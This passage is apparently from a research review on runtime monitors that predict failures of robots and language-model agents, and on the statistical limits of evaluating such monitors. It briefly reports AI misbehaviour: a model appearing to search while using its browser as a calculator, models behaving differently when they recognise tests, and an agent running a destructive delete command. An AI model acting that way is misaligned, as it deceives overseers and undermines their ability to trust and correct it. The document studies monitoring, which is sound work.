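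The shortest delays need as much caution. The fastest detector for the engine-dependent fault raised its first alarm after 146 steps on average, but its AUROC of 0.470 is slightly worse than random guessing. A detector that raises alarms at random will eventually raise one after a disturbance starts, and the delay calculation includes that alarm as a successful detection.

To catch 95% of the disturbed steps, the best detector would have to flag 17% of normal steps when every movement becomes larger, 49% when the change is gradual, 51% when the engine is stuck, and 85% when readings arrive late. Smaller changes are harder to detect. The next-state detector's AUROC was 0.93 when each movement was 2.2 times its normal size, but 0.61 when it was 1.15 times. A fault that builds up slowly begins with these small changes, so the detector is least reliable early on, when a warning would be most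 valuable.

Mittag and colleagues' benchmark measures detection rather than prediction. They count the delays in the table from the start of the disturbance, so none of them is a lead time before a crash. For five of the disturbances, they altered recordings of normal flights by adding noise to the readings or by zeroing, shuffling, shifting or delaying them. The agent never had to deal with those faults, so there was no failure to predict. For the other four, the agent flew with the fault.

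### Slowing-down signals in AI agents

Two of the eight detectors closely resemble the signals that ecologists use to look for critical slowing down. The moving-window detector can include variance and autocorrelation among its statistics, but it flags any unusual combination of statistics rather than a steady rise.

The detector that measures how trajectories separate is more directly related to the recovery rate r. Near an equilibrium, the gap between two states shrinks to e^(−rt) times its original size after time t, as a single disturbance does. The detector averages the logarithm of this ratio, −rt, so its score should rise as r falls.

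Most of this detector's apparent success on the lander came from telling late steps from early ones, because its score tends to rise during any flight. Its AUROC was 0.901 when the researchers compared steps after the start of a disturbance with earlier steps of the same flight, but the same comparison gave 0.812 on flights with no disturbance. When they compared the steps after a disturbance began with the same steps of normal flights, the AUROC was 0.539.

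This result provides little evidence about critical slowing down. A descending lander is not fluctuating around an equilibrium, and most of the disturbances start abruptly. Only one builds up gradually, and nobody has shown that it takes the agent to a tipping point. The moving-window detector had an AUROC of 0.80 on that disturbance, but Mittag and colleagues did not separate the contribution of variance or autocorrelation from that of the other statistics.

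Direct tests of slowing-down signals on game-playing or language-model agents are hard to find and may not exist. The closest is probably *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (2026), which applies the idea to four-rotor drones. A hovering drone suits the theory better than a lander because its controller has to return it to the same position after every gust. If the controller gradually became less stable, the drone might take longer to settle after each gust before it went out of control. An agent that edits files or sends emails has no obvious resting position, so success with drones would not show that the method works for such an agent.

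"Critical slowing down" also has another meaning in this field. In *The RL Perceptron* (2023), a theoretical study of reinforcement learning, it means that an agent takes longer to learn as a penalty in its learning rule approaches a critical size. This slowdown occurs during training and does not warn that a trained agent is about to fail.

### A robot monitor that combines two signals

Robots that learn by imitating people often cope with unfamiliar situations, so a monitor that reacted to unfamiliarity alone would raise many false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces FIPER, a monitor that raises an alarm only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its planned actions are also erratic.

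FIPER measures unfamiliarity with two neural networks. Both receive the same camera images and joint positions, in the condensed form the robot's control network uses. One network has random settings that never change, and the other learns to reproduce its output on observations from successful runs. Their outputs stay close on familiar observations and tend to differ on new ones, so FIPER uses the distance between them as the score.

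For the second signal, FIPER samples many possible plans from the robot's control network at the same position, each a short sequence of movements. If the plans are spread over many distinct options, the robot may be uncertain what to do. FIPER measures this spread with entropy rather than variance, because variance can be high even when all the plans are good. For example, a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side will produce two very different sets of good plans.

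Suppose half of one robot's plans end 10 centimetres to the left and half end 10 centimetres to the right. The variance is 100 square centimetres, but the entropy is only 1 bit because there are just two options. Now suppose a second robot's plans are spread evenly over eight positions, 2 centimetres apart, from 7 centimetres left to 7 centimetres right. The variance is lower, at 21 square centimetres, but the entropy is higher, at 3 bits. The second robot has no clear plan, which shows up in its entropy but not in its variance.

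FIPER adds up each score over a short window, so that one odd moment does not trigger an alarm, and compares the totals with thresholds set from successful runs. Römer and colleagues used 50 such runs for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two tasks on real robots. They caused failures by changing conditions such as the size of the blocks or the starting position of a rope. The table averages results over the five tasks for several versions of the alarm rule. The last column gives the average alarm time in detected failures, as a share of the longest run allowed.

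| Alarm rule | Failures flagged | Successful runs flagged | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, threshold varies over time | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signals, more cautious varying threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both signals, constant threshold | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either signal, constant threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either signal, threshold varies over time | 100% | 95% | 2% |

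Requiring both signals reduces false alarms. With the first kind of threshold, an alarm on either signal would interrupt nearly every successful run. Römer and colleagues present the version in the first row as their main result, and it beat four earlier methods on average accuracy. Still, its false-alarm rate of 35% is high for routine use. If one run in 100 failed, about 97% of the alarms would be false.

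All versions of FIPER except the one in the first row have a mathematical guarantee that limits false alarms on successful runs under familiar conditions. The researchers set the thresholds for these two versions to allow false alarms in 1% to 10% of runs. In the tests, these versions flagged 16% and 13% of successful runs, probably because many of those runs took place under changed conditions.

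An alarm 30% of the way through the allowed time may still come after the decisive mistake. A failure in these tests means that the robot did not finish the task in time, so the percentage does not show when the mistake happened.

### How well can a clock predict failure?

In many robot tests, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, but a failing robot keeps trying until its time is up. Failed runs therefore last longer, which gives a monitor more chances to raise an alarm. Römer and colleagues concluded that an earlier method, which adds up its score from the start of the run, detected failures mainly by how long the runs lasted.

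In November 2026, Li, Fan and colleagues audited FIPER in *EgoOddball* to test how much the length of a run could explain its results. They replaced FIPER's scores with a count of the steps so far and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. This "clock" receives no camera images and no information about the robot's actions. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successful runs not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

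| Task | FIPER, balanced accuracy | Clock, balanced accuracy | FIPER, lateness charged | Clock, lateness charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.542 | 0.511 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.500 |
| PushT (pushing a T-shaped block) | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.554 | 0.525 |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.676 | 0.498 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.833 |

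The clock did at least as well as FIPER on four of the five tasks. The gap was largest on PushT, where every failed run lasted the full 38 steps. FIPER flagged 98% of the failures there but also 56% of the successful runs. The clock flagged all the failures and only 6% of the successes.

Anyone can calculate the best possible score for a clock from the lengths of the runs, without building a monitor. A clock set to step t raises an alarm in every run that reaches that step. Let S be the share of successful runs that end before step t, and F the share of failed runs that do. The clock leaves a share S of the successes alone and flags a share 1 − F of the failures, so its balanced accuracy is

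½(S + 1 − F) = ½(1 + S − F).

The ceiling is the value of this formula at the step where S − F is largest.

In a small example, a robot has at most 11 steps per run, numbered 0 to 10. Five successful runs last 4, 5, 6, 7 and 11 steps, and five failed runs last 8, 11, 11, 11 and 11. If the clock goes off at step 7, four of the five successes have already ended and none of the failures have. S is 0.8 and F is 0, so the balanced accuracy is 0.9. No other step does better, because going off at step 6 would add a false alarm in the run that lasts 7 steps, and waiting until step 8 would miss the shortest failure. The score of 0.9 comes entirely from the rule for ending a run, although it would look impressive in a paper.

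The columns headed "lateness charged" use a measure that Römer and colleagues introduced because they considered accuracy alone a poor test of prediction. It gives less credit for a detected failure the later the alarm comes. In the example, the alarm at step 7 comes 70% of the way to step 10, so each detected failure earns 0.3 points instead of 1. The clock's score falls to ½(0.3 + 0.8), or 0.55. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, as does one that always raises it at the first step.

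FIPER kept some of its advantage over the clock when the score took lateness into account. The clock never did significantly better than FIPER, and it did clearly worse at stacking blocks and folding the rope. But FIPER scored only 0.542 on sorting and 0.554 on PushT, a little above the 0.5 that a monitor gets if it never warns. A clock set with hindsight to the best step would have scored slightly higher than FIPER on PushT (0.570) and stacking (0.646).

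FIPER's scores also reflect some hindsight, because its developers chose the window length and threshold type by their results on the test runs. When Li and colleagues made these choices on half of the runs and tested them on the other half, the lateness-adjusted score fell by an average of 0.04, and by 0.15 on the rope task, which has only 20 test runs.

Comparing only the runs still in progress at a given moment also removes the clock's advantage. These runs have all lasted equally long, so the clock's prediction is the same for each and scores exactly 0.5, which is chance. A quarter of the way through the allowed time, FIPER scored 0.547 on sorting and 0.601 on stacking, both better than chance. On PushT it scored 0.533 and did not clearly beat chance then or at either of the two later moments.

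FIPER does more than flag runs that last longer than successful ones. Li and colleagues counted how many of its correct alarms came after 95% of the successful calibration runs had finished. The share was 3% for stacking, 21% for PushT and 22% for sorting. It reached 70% only for pushing a chair, where there were just ten failures. FIPER's main weakness on PushT was raising too many early alarms in runs that went on to succeed.

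The problem extends beyond FIPER. Li and colleagues calculated the clock's ceiling for 25 sets of recordings released with three monitors, and it was at least 0.76 in 21 of them. They also ran 816 new trials with GR00T N1.7, a robot-control model. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500 when every run lasted the same time and 0.965 when runs stopped at success. They wrote down their plan before these trials, so this result is stronger evidence than their reanalysis of old recordings.

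They then fixed all the monitors and ran 1,248 new trials to measure how much camera images added to information about the robot's position and actions. The images raised AUROC by 0.0035, less than the 0.02 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest improvement that would matter. The test covered only two tasks, and the robot's actions already reflect what its camera sees, so the result does not show that images are useless to monitors in general.

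Elapsed time is still useful information, since an operator can see that a robot is taking unusually long, and a stuck robot may well need help. An alarm based on elapsed time is a simple rule that a more elaborate method ought to beat, like the automatic alarm after every earthquake. But it would be a poor guide to sudden catastrophes. In the lava games, a catastrophe ends the run at once, so a failed run can be shorter than a successful one.

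### Alarms after the failure has begun

The audit's scores depend only on whether a run eventually failed, so they cannot give a lead time. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) records when each failure began. For most kinds of failure, this time is the average of three people's judgements. For failures the researchers caused in simulation, it comes from the original labels.

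Their monitor learns from successful demonstrations how the camera view normally changes over the next four steps, given the movements the robot is told to make. It raises an alarm when the actual view fits that expectation poorly. They tested it on four tasks, including picking up a needle and holding back artificial tissue, with 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. Using a camera on the robot's wrist, it detected 95.6% of the failures with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. The false-alarm rate is based on two alarms in 80 successful runs, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%.

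These figures are far better than FIPER's, but they measure detection, not prediction. Huang and colleagues counted a failure as detected only if the alarm came at or after its start. On average, the alarm came 0.98 seconds after the start. The delay was 0.07 seconds when simulated blood covered the camera and 3.4 seconds when the robot had to pick up a needle from an unusual starting position. A surgeon can still pick up a dropped needle after a one-second delay, but that is too late to prevent bleeding from a cut artery.

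The researchers deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures, for example by forcing the gripper open. The monitor detected 99% of these and 88% of those the robot produced by itself. It detected only 46% of the failures when it used a fixed camera that showed the whole workspace.

Huang and colleagues also adapted FIPER's two signals to the same tasks. The signal for unfamiliar observations detected 42% of failures using wrist-camera images, and the signal for erratic plans detected 29%. The researchers tested the signals separately, so the experiment does not show how well FIPER's combined rule would have worked. A robot can fail while its plans remain consistent. In simulation, when they made a needle or a ring slip from the gripper, the erratic-plan signal raised no alarm in any of the 40 runs.

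## Can a language-model agent's failure be predicted mid-task?

Language-model agents give a monitor more to read than robots do. An agent that repairs software or searches the web leaves a written record of its commands, their results and often its reasoning. A failure monitor reads the record so far, estimates whether the run will fail and updates the estimate as the run continues.

In these studies, failure nearly always means that the agent did not complete its task, for example because its code failed the tests or its answer was wrong. Researchers want to predict these failures mainly to save money, because a failing run can use a lot of computing time before anyone knows the result.

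Training a monitor requires finished runs with a label on each step. The simplest method labels every step of a failed run as failing, but many failed runs start with good steps that also appear in successful ones. Some researchers therefore label as failing only the steps shortly before the end, or those from the first uncorrected mistake onwards. A monitor trained on mistakes learns to detect a mistake the agent has already made, which is easier than predicting failure before the agent makes one.

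### Monitors that read the agent's record

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that estimates the chance of failure within a chosen number of further steps. A fixed program first converts each step into a standard record of details such as the action, tool and result. The monitor then sorts these records into 16 or 32 event types learned during training. A recurrent network keeps a running summary of the events and uses it to update the risk estimate, so the same event can affect the estimate differently depending on what came before.

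In one customer-service run, an agent tried to restore picture messaging on a customer's phone. It kept repeating repairs but never changed the network setting. PrefixGuard raised its first alarm at step 13, and the run failed at step 20.

Huang and colleagues set PrefixGuard's alarm threshold on successful runs, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 10%. On four benchmarks, including web browsing, customer service and command-line work, it detected an average of 56.1% to 93.0% of failures. Two older methods caught at least 81% of failures on three of the benchmarks, but usually just before the run ended. On a scale where 0 is the end of the run, average lead times were 0.15 to 0.39 for PrefixGuard and 0.03 to 0.12 for the older methods. Predicting further ahead gave earlier alarms but sometimes caught fewer failures.

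The researchers split their data by run and did not test PrefixGuard on new tasks or agents, so it is unclear how much it had learned about the particular tasks.

In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to audit teams of agents. After each step, the auditor either lets the run continue or raises an alarm and identifies the step and agent responsible. It looks for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction could have turned the failure into a success. Training began with pairs of records that differed by one step. One ended just before the decisive error, when the auditor should let the run continue, and the other ended just after it, when the auditor should raise an alarm. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the auditor for identifying the right step and agent.

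On test runs, the auditor found the exact step of the decisive error in 59.5% of failures and had a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found the step in 54.0% of failures, but its false-alarm rate was 43.2%. Exact-F1, which penalises missed errors, misplaced alarms and false alarms, was 66.4 for the auditor and 46.6 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

These figures probably overstate the auditor's accuracy. At least 580 of the 1,114 failed runs contain errors that the researchers planted, which may be easier to spot than an agent's own. The auditor's Exact-F1 was 77 to 79 on maths and coding, where most of the errors were planted, but 49 on web research and similar tasks, where most arose naturally. The researchers also removed successful runs in which a tool call had failed, so the 2.4% does not cover the common case of an agent that recovers from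 an error.

The auditor's timing is a bigger problem for preventing catastrophes. It receives each action together with its result, so it can stop the next step but not the one that contains the error. That helps when a wrong intermediate answer has yet to spread through a team of agents. But at PocketOS the decisive error was arguably the delete command itself, which this kind of auditor would have received only after it ran.

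Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, also looked for the first uncorrected error, but with simpler signs. They counted repeated actions, loops and error messages, and asked the agent several times at each step what it intended to do, to see how much its answers varied. A monitor using both kinds of sign had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.85 across five models and two benchmarks. Steps after an error also come later in the run, so part of this score may reflect elapsed time, as it did for the robot clock.

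In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a small language model as a monitor for more recent coding agents, which ran GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The monitor reads only the step number and the last three actions with their results, and it learned only from final outcomes. At step 5, its AUROC on the GPT-5.6 Luna runs was about 0.64, while the same model without this training scored below 0.5. When the researchers compared points at which runs had cost similar amounts, step number alone scored 0.47 to 0.53, so the monitor was using more than the step number.

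The alarm thresholds were less dependable. Liang and colleagues aimed to stop at most 5% of successful runs. On one set of GPT-5.6 Luna runs, the monitor stopped 1% of the successes and 5% of the failures. On a second set, with costlier tasks, it stopped 28% of the successes (40 of 144). On one set of Claude runs, it stopped none. A false-alarm rate measured on one group of tasks may therefore be badly wrong for another, even when both consist of ordinary programming work.

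### Probes inside the model

A probe is used to predict failure from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, rather than from its behaviour. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations at the end of the agent's action in each round. They fitted a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability of failure. They tested three small language models in TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

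In TextCraft, the probe's AUROC after one round was 0.86 for one model and 0.81 for another. In WebShop, it was near chance after one round for one model, while for another it rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third. Behavioural signs such as error messages were barely better than chance in the first round and became informative only around the third or fourth.

Ruan and colleagues used the probe to stop runs at any of the first six rounds. Each added check can stop more successful runs by mistake, but the total depends on how often the checks stop the same runs. If two checks each pass 98% of successful runs, between 96% and 98% pass both. The researchers therefore chose the thresholds together, aiming to let 90% of successful runs finish. In the best case, this saved 60.2% of the tokens (the pieces of text that a model generates).

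Showing that a monitor has a low false-alarm rate takes many successful runs. Suppose a monitor stops none of n successful test runs. If its true false-alarm rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when n reaches 299. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% therefore needs at least 299 successful runs, however good the monitor is. Successful runs are easy to collect, but showing with the same confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of catastrophes would require at least 299 catastrophes.

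### Confidence that comes too late

An agent can also report its confidence. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested how early such reports predict failure. They gave five models difficult research questions, a search engine, a tool for reading web pages, and up to 80 tool calls per run. At each step they recorded the agent's stated confidence, from 0 to 100, and several measures of how uncertain the model was about its choice of words.

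Halfway through a run, none of these measures had an average AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. At the last step, stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85, but by then the agent had finished its work.

An alarm based on stated confidence halfway through a task would have been almost useless. Flagging every run with a confidence below 90 would have caught 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the flagged runs failed, compared with 62% of all runs.

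Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent gives up one line of search and tries another. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched first for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters who taught Nobel laureates, and then for both together. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 over these searches, then rose to 95 after the combined search led to the right man, Francis L. Bartels. The earlier scores were reasonable for searches the agent later abandoned, so they gave little indication of how the run would end.

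On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, 87% of runs contained at least one path switch, and the average was 8.5. To check whether question difficulty explained the change in how informative confidence was, Li and colleagues grouped one model's questions by how often it had answered them correctly in eight attempts. In every group, confidence was close to useless just before the last switch and much more informative five steps after it.

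| Questions | Correct answers | AUROC one step before the last switch | AUROC five steps after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 4.8% | 0.490 | 0.742 |
| Medium | 50.3% | 0.539 | 0.821 |
| Easy | 90.9% | 0.567 | 0.766 |

A live monitor could not use this pattern directly, because nobody knows that a switch is the last one until the run is over.

The wording of the confidence question may have contributed to the weak early signal. In the main experiment, agents rated their confidence that the current step would produce useful information, not that the final answer would be right. With one of the models, Li and colleagues tried two versions that asked about the final answer and found the same late rise. But both versions asked about continuing along the current path, so they too left out the possibility that the agent would later switch paths.

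Early confidence was more informative on command-line tasks, where AUROCs at the halfway point ranged from 0.655 to 0.781 across three models. An agent that has changed files cannot start again as easily as one that has only read web pages, and agents switched paths less often on command-line tasks. This is mildly encouraging for predicting catastrophes, which also come from actions with lasting effects. However, the benchmark has only 89 tasks, and the scores combine easy and hard ones.

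An outside observer may also notice trouble before the agent reports it. Li and colleagues had a second model look for repeated failed searches in one agent's runs. Halfway through the runs, the second model's AUROC was 0.680, compared with 0.560 for the agent's own confidence.

They recommend waiting until a research run ends and restarting it if the final confidence is low. In their tests, this produced more correct answers than interrupting the agent partway, for a similar number of steps. The advice makes sense when an operator can discard a wrong answer and try again, which isn't possible after a catastrophe.

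### Hard tasks or failing runs?

A monitor can score well without detecting anything about the run in progress, because some tasks are harder than others. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two real software tasks that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second only once. A predictor could therefore score well by ignoring the run and using each task's failure rate as its score, giving 0.1 to every run of the first task and 0.9 to every run of the second.

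The ten failed runs and ten successful ones make 100 pairs, and a tie earns half a point.

| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Ranking | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second task | First task | 81 | Correct | 81 |
| First task | First task | 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Second task | Second task | 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| First task | Second task | 1 | Wrong | 0 |

Across both tasks, the predictor scores 90 out of 100 points, an AUROC of 0.90. Within either task, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The predictor therefore distinguishes the harder task from the easier one but does not predict which runs within a task will fail.

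In general, the AUROC for all runs together is

A = w·A_same + (1 − w)·A_different,

where w is the share of pairs in which the same model attempted the same task. A_same is the AUROC for those pairs and A_different is the AUROC for all the others. In the example, w is 0.18. In the main collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, it was at most 0.00068, so more than 99.93% of the pairs compared different tasks or different models. With w that small, raising A_same from 0.5 to a perfect 1 would add only about 0.0003 to the total. The usual score therefore barely reflects the ability that a mid-run monitor needs.

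A predictor that used only the outcomes of other attempts at the same task, and no data from the run itself, scored up to 0.945. It would not work on a new task, which has no earlier attempts. A more practical version, which used the task description and the name of the software project, scored about 0.6. On a benchmark with difficulty ratings, a predictor that used only those ratings and the subject area scored 0.826, higher than the monitor that read the run.

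The researchers then compared failed attempts only with successful attempts by the same model at the same task. The table shows their results for about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama 3 models.

| What the predictor used | AUROC, all pairs | AUROC, same task and model |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
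| Outcomes of other attempts only | 0.945 | 0.500 |

Early monitors generally scored between 0.50 and 0.55 within a task. On runs by a stronger coding model, the within-task score stayed at chance through 20 turns. One published monitor, EarlyEval, had an overall AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, but its within-task score after one step was only 0.49 to 0.52.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found a version of the clock problem. Some researchers test a monitor a quarter of the way through each run, but nobody can know where that point is until the run ends. One monitor scored 0.630 at that point and 0.566 after a fixed number of turns. Predicting failure from the run's final length alone scored 0.614. The halfway results in *Last Step Matters* use the same kind of checkpoint, so results on live runs could be even weaker.

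Early prediction may be difficult because the outcome is often still undecided. In *Dream2Discern*, a follow-up to AgentForesight, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a monitor with a weighted accuracy above 90% on two benchmarks. They also took recorded runs, changed one action or tool response, and let the agents continue. Of the continuations that began from failed runs, 85.7% succeeded. Some of these might have succeeded without the change, since agents often fail at a task on one attempt and solve it on the next, but that too would suggest that the failed runs were not bound to fail.

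The failures of weaker agents were easier to predict. Among 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The individual scores are rough because they come from about 1,000 pairs in total, but the trend across models was statistically significant. If the trend continues, failures will become harder to predict as agents improve, though they will also become less frequent.

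### Can both probe results be right?

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested probes, on two coding models that had each attempted 500 tasks ten times. The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. For the second model, the data ruled out a score above about 0.55. Probes could identify the software project almost perfectly, so the activations did contain plenty of information about the task.

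This is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.86 after one round of TextCraft. Ruan and colleagues tested their probes on tasks left out of training, so the probes could not have memorised which tasks were hard. But they could have learned general signs of difficulty, such as a complicated recipe. In that case, stopping runs early would still save tokens, but most of the lost successes would be on hard tasks. A monitor can let 90% of all successful runs finish and still stop most of the rare successes on the hardest tasks.

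The experiments also differed in model size and run length, so both results could be correct. Ruan and colleagues used small models, with at most about 7 billion parameters, and weaker agents seem to fail more predictably. More than a third of their runs ended within two rounds, so the first round was often a large part of the run, whereas a coding agent has barely started after one turn.

Ruan and colleagues already have the data to largely settle whether their probes predict failure or mostly measure task difficulty. They ran each task four or eight times, so they can compare failed and successful attempts at the same task. If the AUROC within tasks were well above 0.5, activations would give early warning for small agents on short tasks, and researchers could then test stronger agents. A score near 0.5 would mean that the probes had mostly measured difficulty.

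StopLoss cannot be checked this way because each agent attempted each task only once. AgentForesight partly avoids the problem because many of its failed runs are copies of successful runs with an error planted in them, so both versions involve the same task.

### How accurate must a monitor be to save money?

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated this by replaying recorded runs with a fixed token budget. They first tried a policy that used another model's results to favour tasks likely to succeed with few tokens. With 2 million tokens, it solved 162 tasks on one model's runs, compared with 53 for a policy that took the tasks in turn.

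They then added artificial monitors of known accuracy, which could stop a run after five turns. Early stopping increased the number of tasks solved only if the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. Real monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55 after five turns. On another set of runs, even a perfect monitor did not help with budgets of 10 million tokens or less.

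This seems to conflict with the results of Liang and colleagues, whose monitor reduced the cost per solved task by 4.5% on one set of runs with an AUROC of only 0.62. But they compared it with running every task to the end, while the break-even figure is for an operator who already directs effort towards easier tasks. A weak monitor may look useful in the first comparison partly because it stops hard tasks early.

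The range of 0.84 to 0.93 reflects a trade-off between wasted tokens and lost successes. An operator trying to prevent an irreversible loss would weigh false alarms very differently, so the range is not a standard for catastrophe monitors.

### An easier problem than catastrophe

The failures in these studies are mostly ordinary, reversible and common in the training data. For example, 83% of the roughly 80,000 runs by the Llama 3 models failed. The results so far give little reason to expect better predictions of an unseen catastrophe, for which there are no examples to learn from.

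Alarms also look more trustworthy when failures are common. On the runs where StopLoss stopped 1% of the successes and 5% of the failures, six of its nine alarms were right. If it stopped the same percentages but only one run in 10,000 failed, about one alarm in 2,000 would be right.

A monitor trained on task outcomes may also miss bad behavior in runs that count as successful. Huang and colleagues checked 265 customer-service runs that a benchmark had marked as successful and found that 21 broke at least one of the shop's rules, for example by trying to change an order that the agent could no longer change. Using outcomes as labels trains a monitor to treat such runs as safe. An agent that fixed a bug but deleted a customer's only backup along the way could also count as a success if the code passed its tests.

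An agent, unlike a volcano, might also respond to being watched.

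## How can a monitor be tested against a catastrophe that has not happened?

A clean record, such as 10,000 runs without a catastrophe, is the simplest evidence that an agent is safe. It puts an upper bound on the likely rate of catastrophes, provided that future runs resemble past ones. It doesn't test whether the monitor can detect a catastrophe, because a monitor that would catch every catastrophe and one that would catch none can look the same until one occurs. Developers can count false alarms on clean runs, but to measure detection they need a substitute for a real catastrophe.

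### What 10,000 clean runs prove

Suppose that runs are independent and that each has the same chance p of ending in catastrophe. The chance that n runs all end safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking natural logarithms gives

n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of n clean runs in a row would be less than 5%. This is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

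After 10,000 clean runs, a developer can be 95% confident that the catastrophe rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the next million runs would still include 300 catastrophes. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million clean runs.

Adding up the limits for different kinds of catastrophe overstates the limit on the total risk. A developer who adds a limit of 0.03% for each of ten kinds gets 0.3%, although the same 10,000 runs limit the total for all ten to 0.03%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining limits in this way makes the result even more pessimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the record with everything else known about the risk rather than relying on the upper limit alone, but little else may be known about a new kind of failure.

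Runs are often not independent. If the 10,000 runs are 100 attempts at each of 100 tasks, and the danger comes from particular tasks, the record covers only 100 independent cases. The upper limit on the share of dangerous tasks is then about 3%.

The inference also fails if the agent changes. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often several OpenAI models misbehaved in real use. Extremist content appeared in about 0.1 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5 and 2.0 of every 100,000 from its successor, GPT-5.1. Someone who checked 300,000 GPT-5 responses would probably have found no extremist content, and could have correctly concluded that GPT-5's rate was below 1 in 100,000, but GPT-5.1's rate was twice that limit.

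Tasks change too, as users find new uses for an agent or connect it to new tools. An agent may also behave better when it recognises a test, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, but did the same for only 5.4% of real conversations.

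### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues therefore replaced artificial tests with real conversations between users and an earlier model. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. An automated auditor searched the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and other models counted the known kinds. GPT-5.2 judged these replays to be tests about as rarely as it did real conversations.

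Williams and colleagues also calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour could be without their auditor finding it. They sampled about 700,000 responses from real use of GPT-5.4 and found no new kind. The rule of three would put the upper limit at about 0.4 per 100,000 responses, but only if the auditor could recognise a new problem from a single example. They assumed only that the auditor would notice a problem that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. This raised the limit to 2.9 per 100,000, or about 20 cases in the sample.

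One past case supports the assumption about the auditor. GPT-5.1 had begun using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. When the researchers later replayed conversations with GPT-5.1, the auditor found this "calculator hacking", so the method would have revealed it before release. The researchers consider this evidence limited because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. The test was also retrospective.

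Predicting how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in real use proved harder. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results from real use. They predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, their forecasts were on average no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay and the real system, which engineers may be able to fix.

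Replaying old conversations can miss a rare catastrophe, and better engineering would not solve this. If a catastrophe occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Replays may also miss failures that depend on capabilities the earlier model lacked.

### Withholding a whole kind of failure

Developers can also treat a known kind of failure as if it were unknown. They remove every example of it from the training data, build the monitor and fix its threshold, then test the monitor on the removed examples. Volcanologists have done the same by withholding all the data from a volcano and testing on it. Feng and colleagues withheld seven kinds of failure from monitors of language models, and their best combined monitor missed more than half of the failures.

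Testing a monitor on kinds of failure withheld from its training gives a detection rate for failures outside the training data, which a clean record does not. But for predicting performance on the next new kind, the sample size is the number of withheld kinds, however many examples of each there are. Suppose a monitor detects all seven withheld kinds. A monitor that misses 35% of all kinds would still have a 5% chance of this result (0.65⁷), so the monitor could still miss about a third of new kinds.

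Even that estimate assumes that the withheld kinds of failure are a random sample of those that could happen. Developers can withhold only failures that somebody has already thought of, and these may be easier to detect than the rest. The monitor's builders also know which failures they withheld, and this knowledge can influence its design. If the monitor is a language model, its original training data may include descriptions of those failures.

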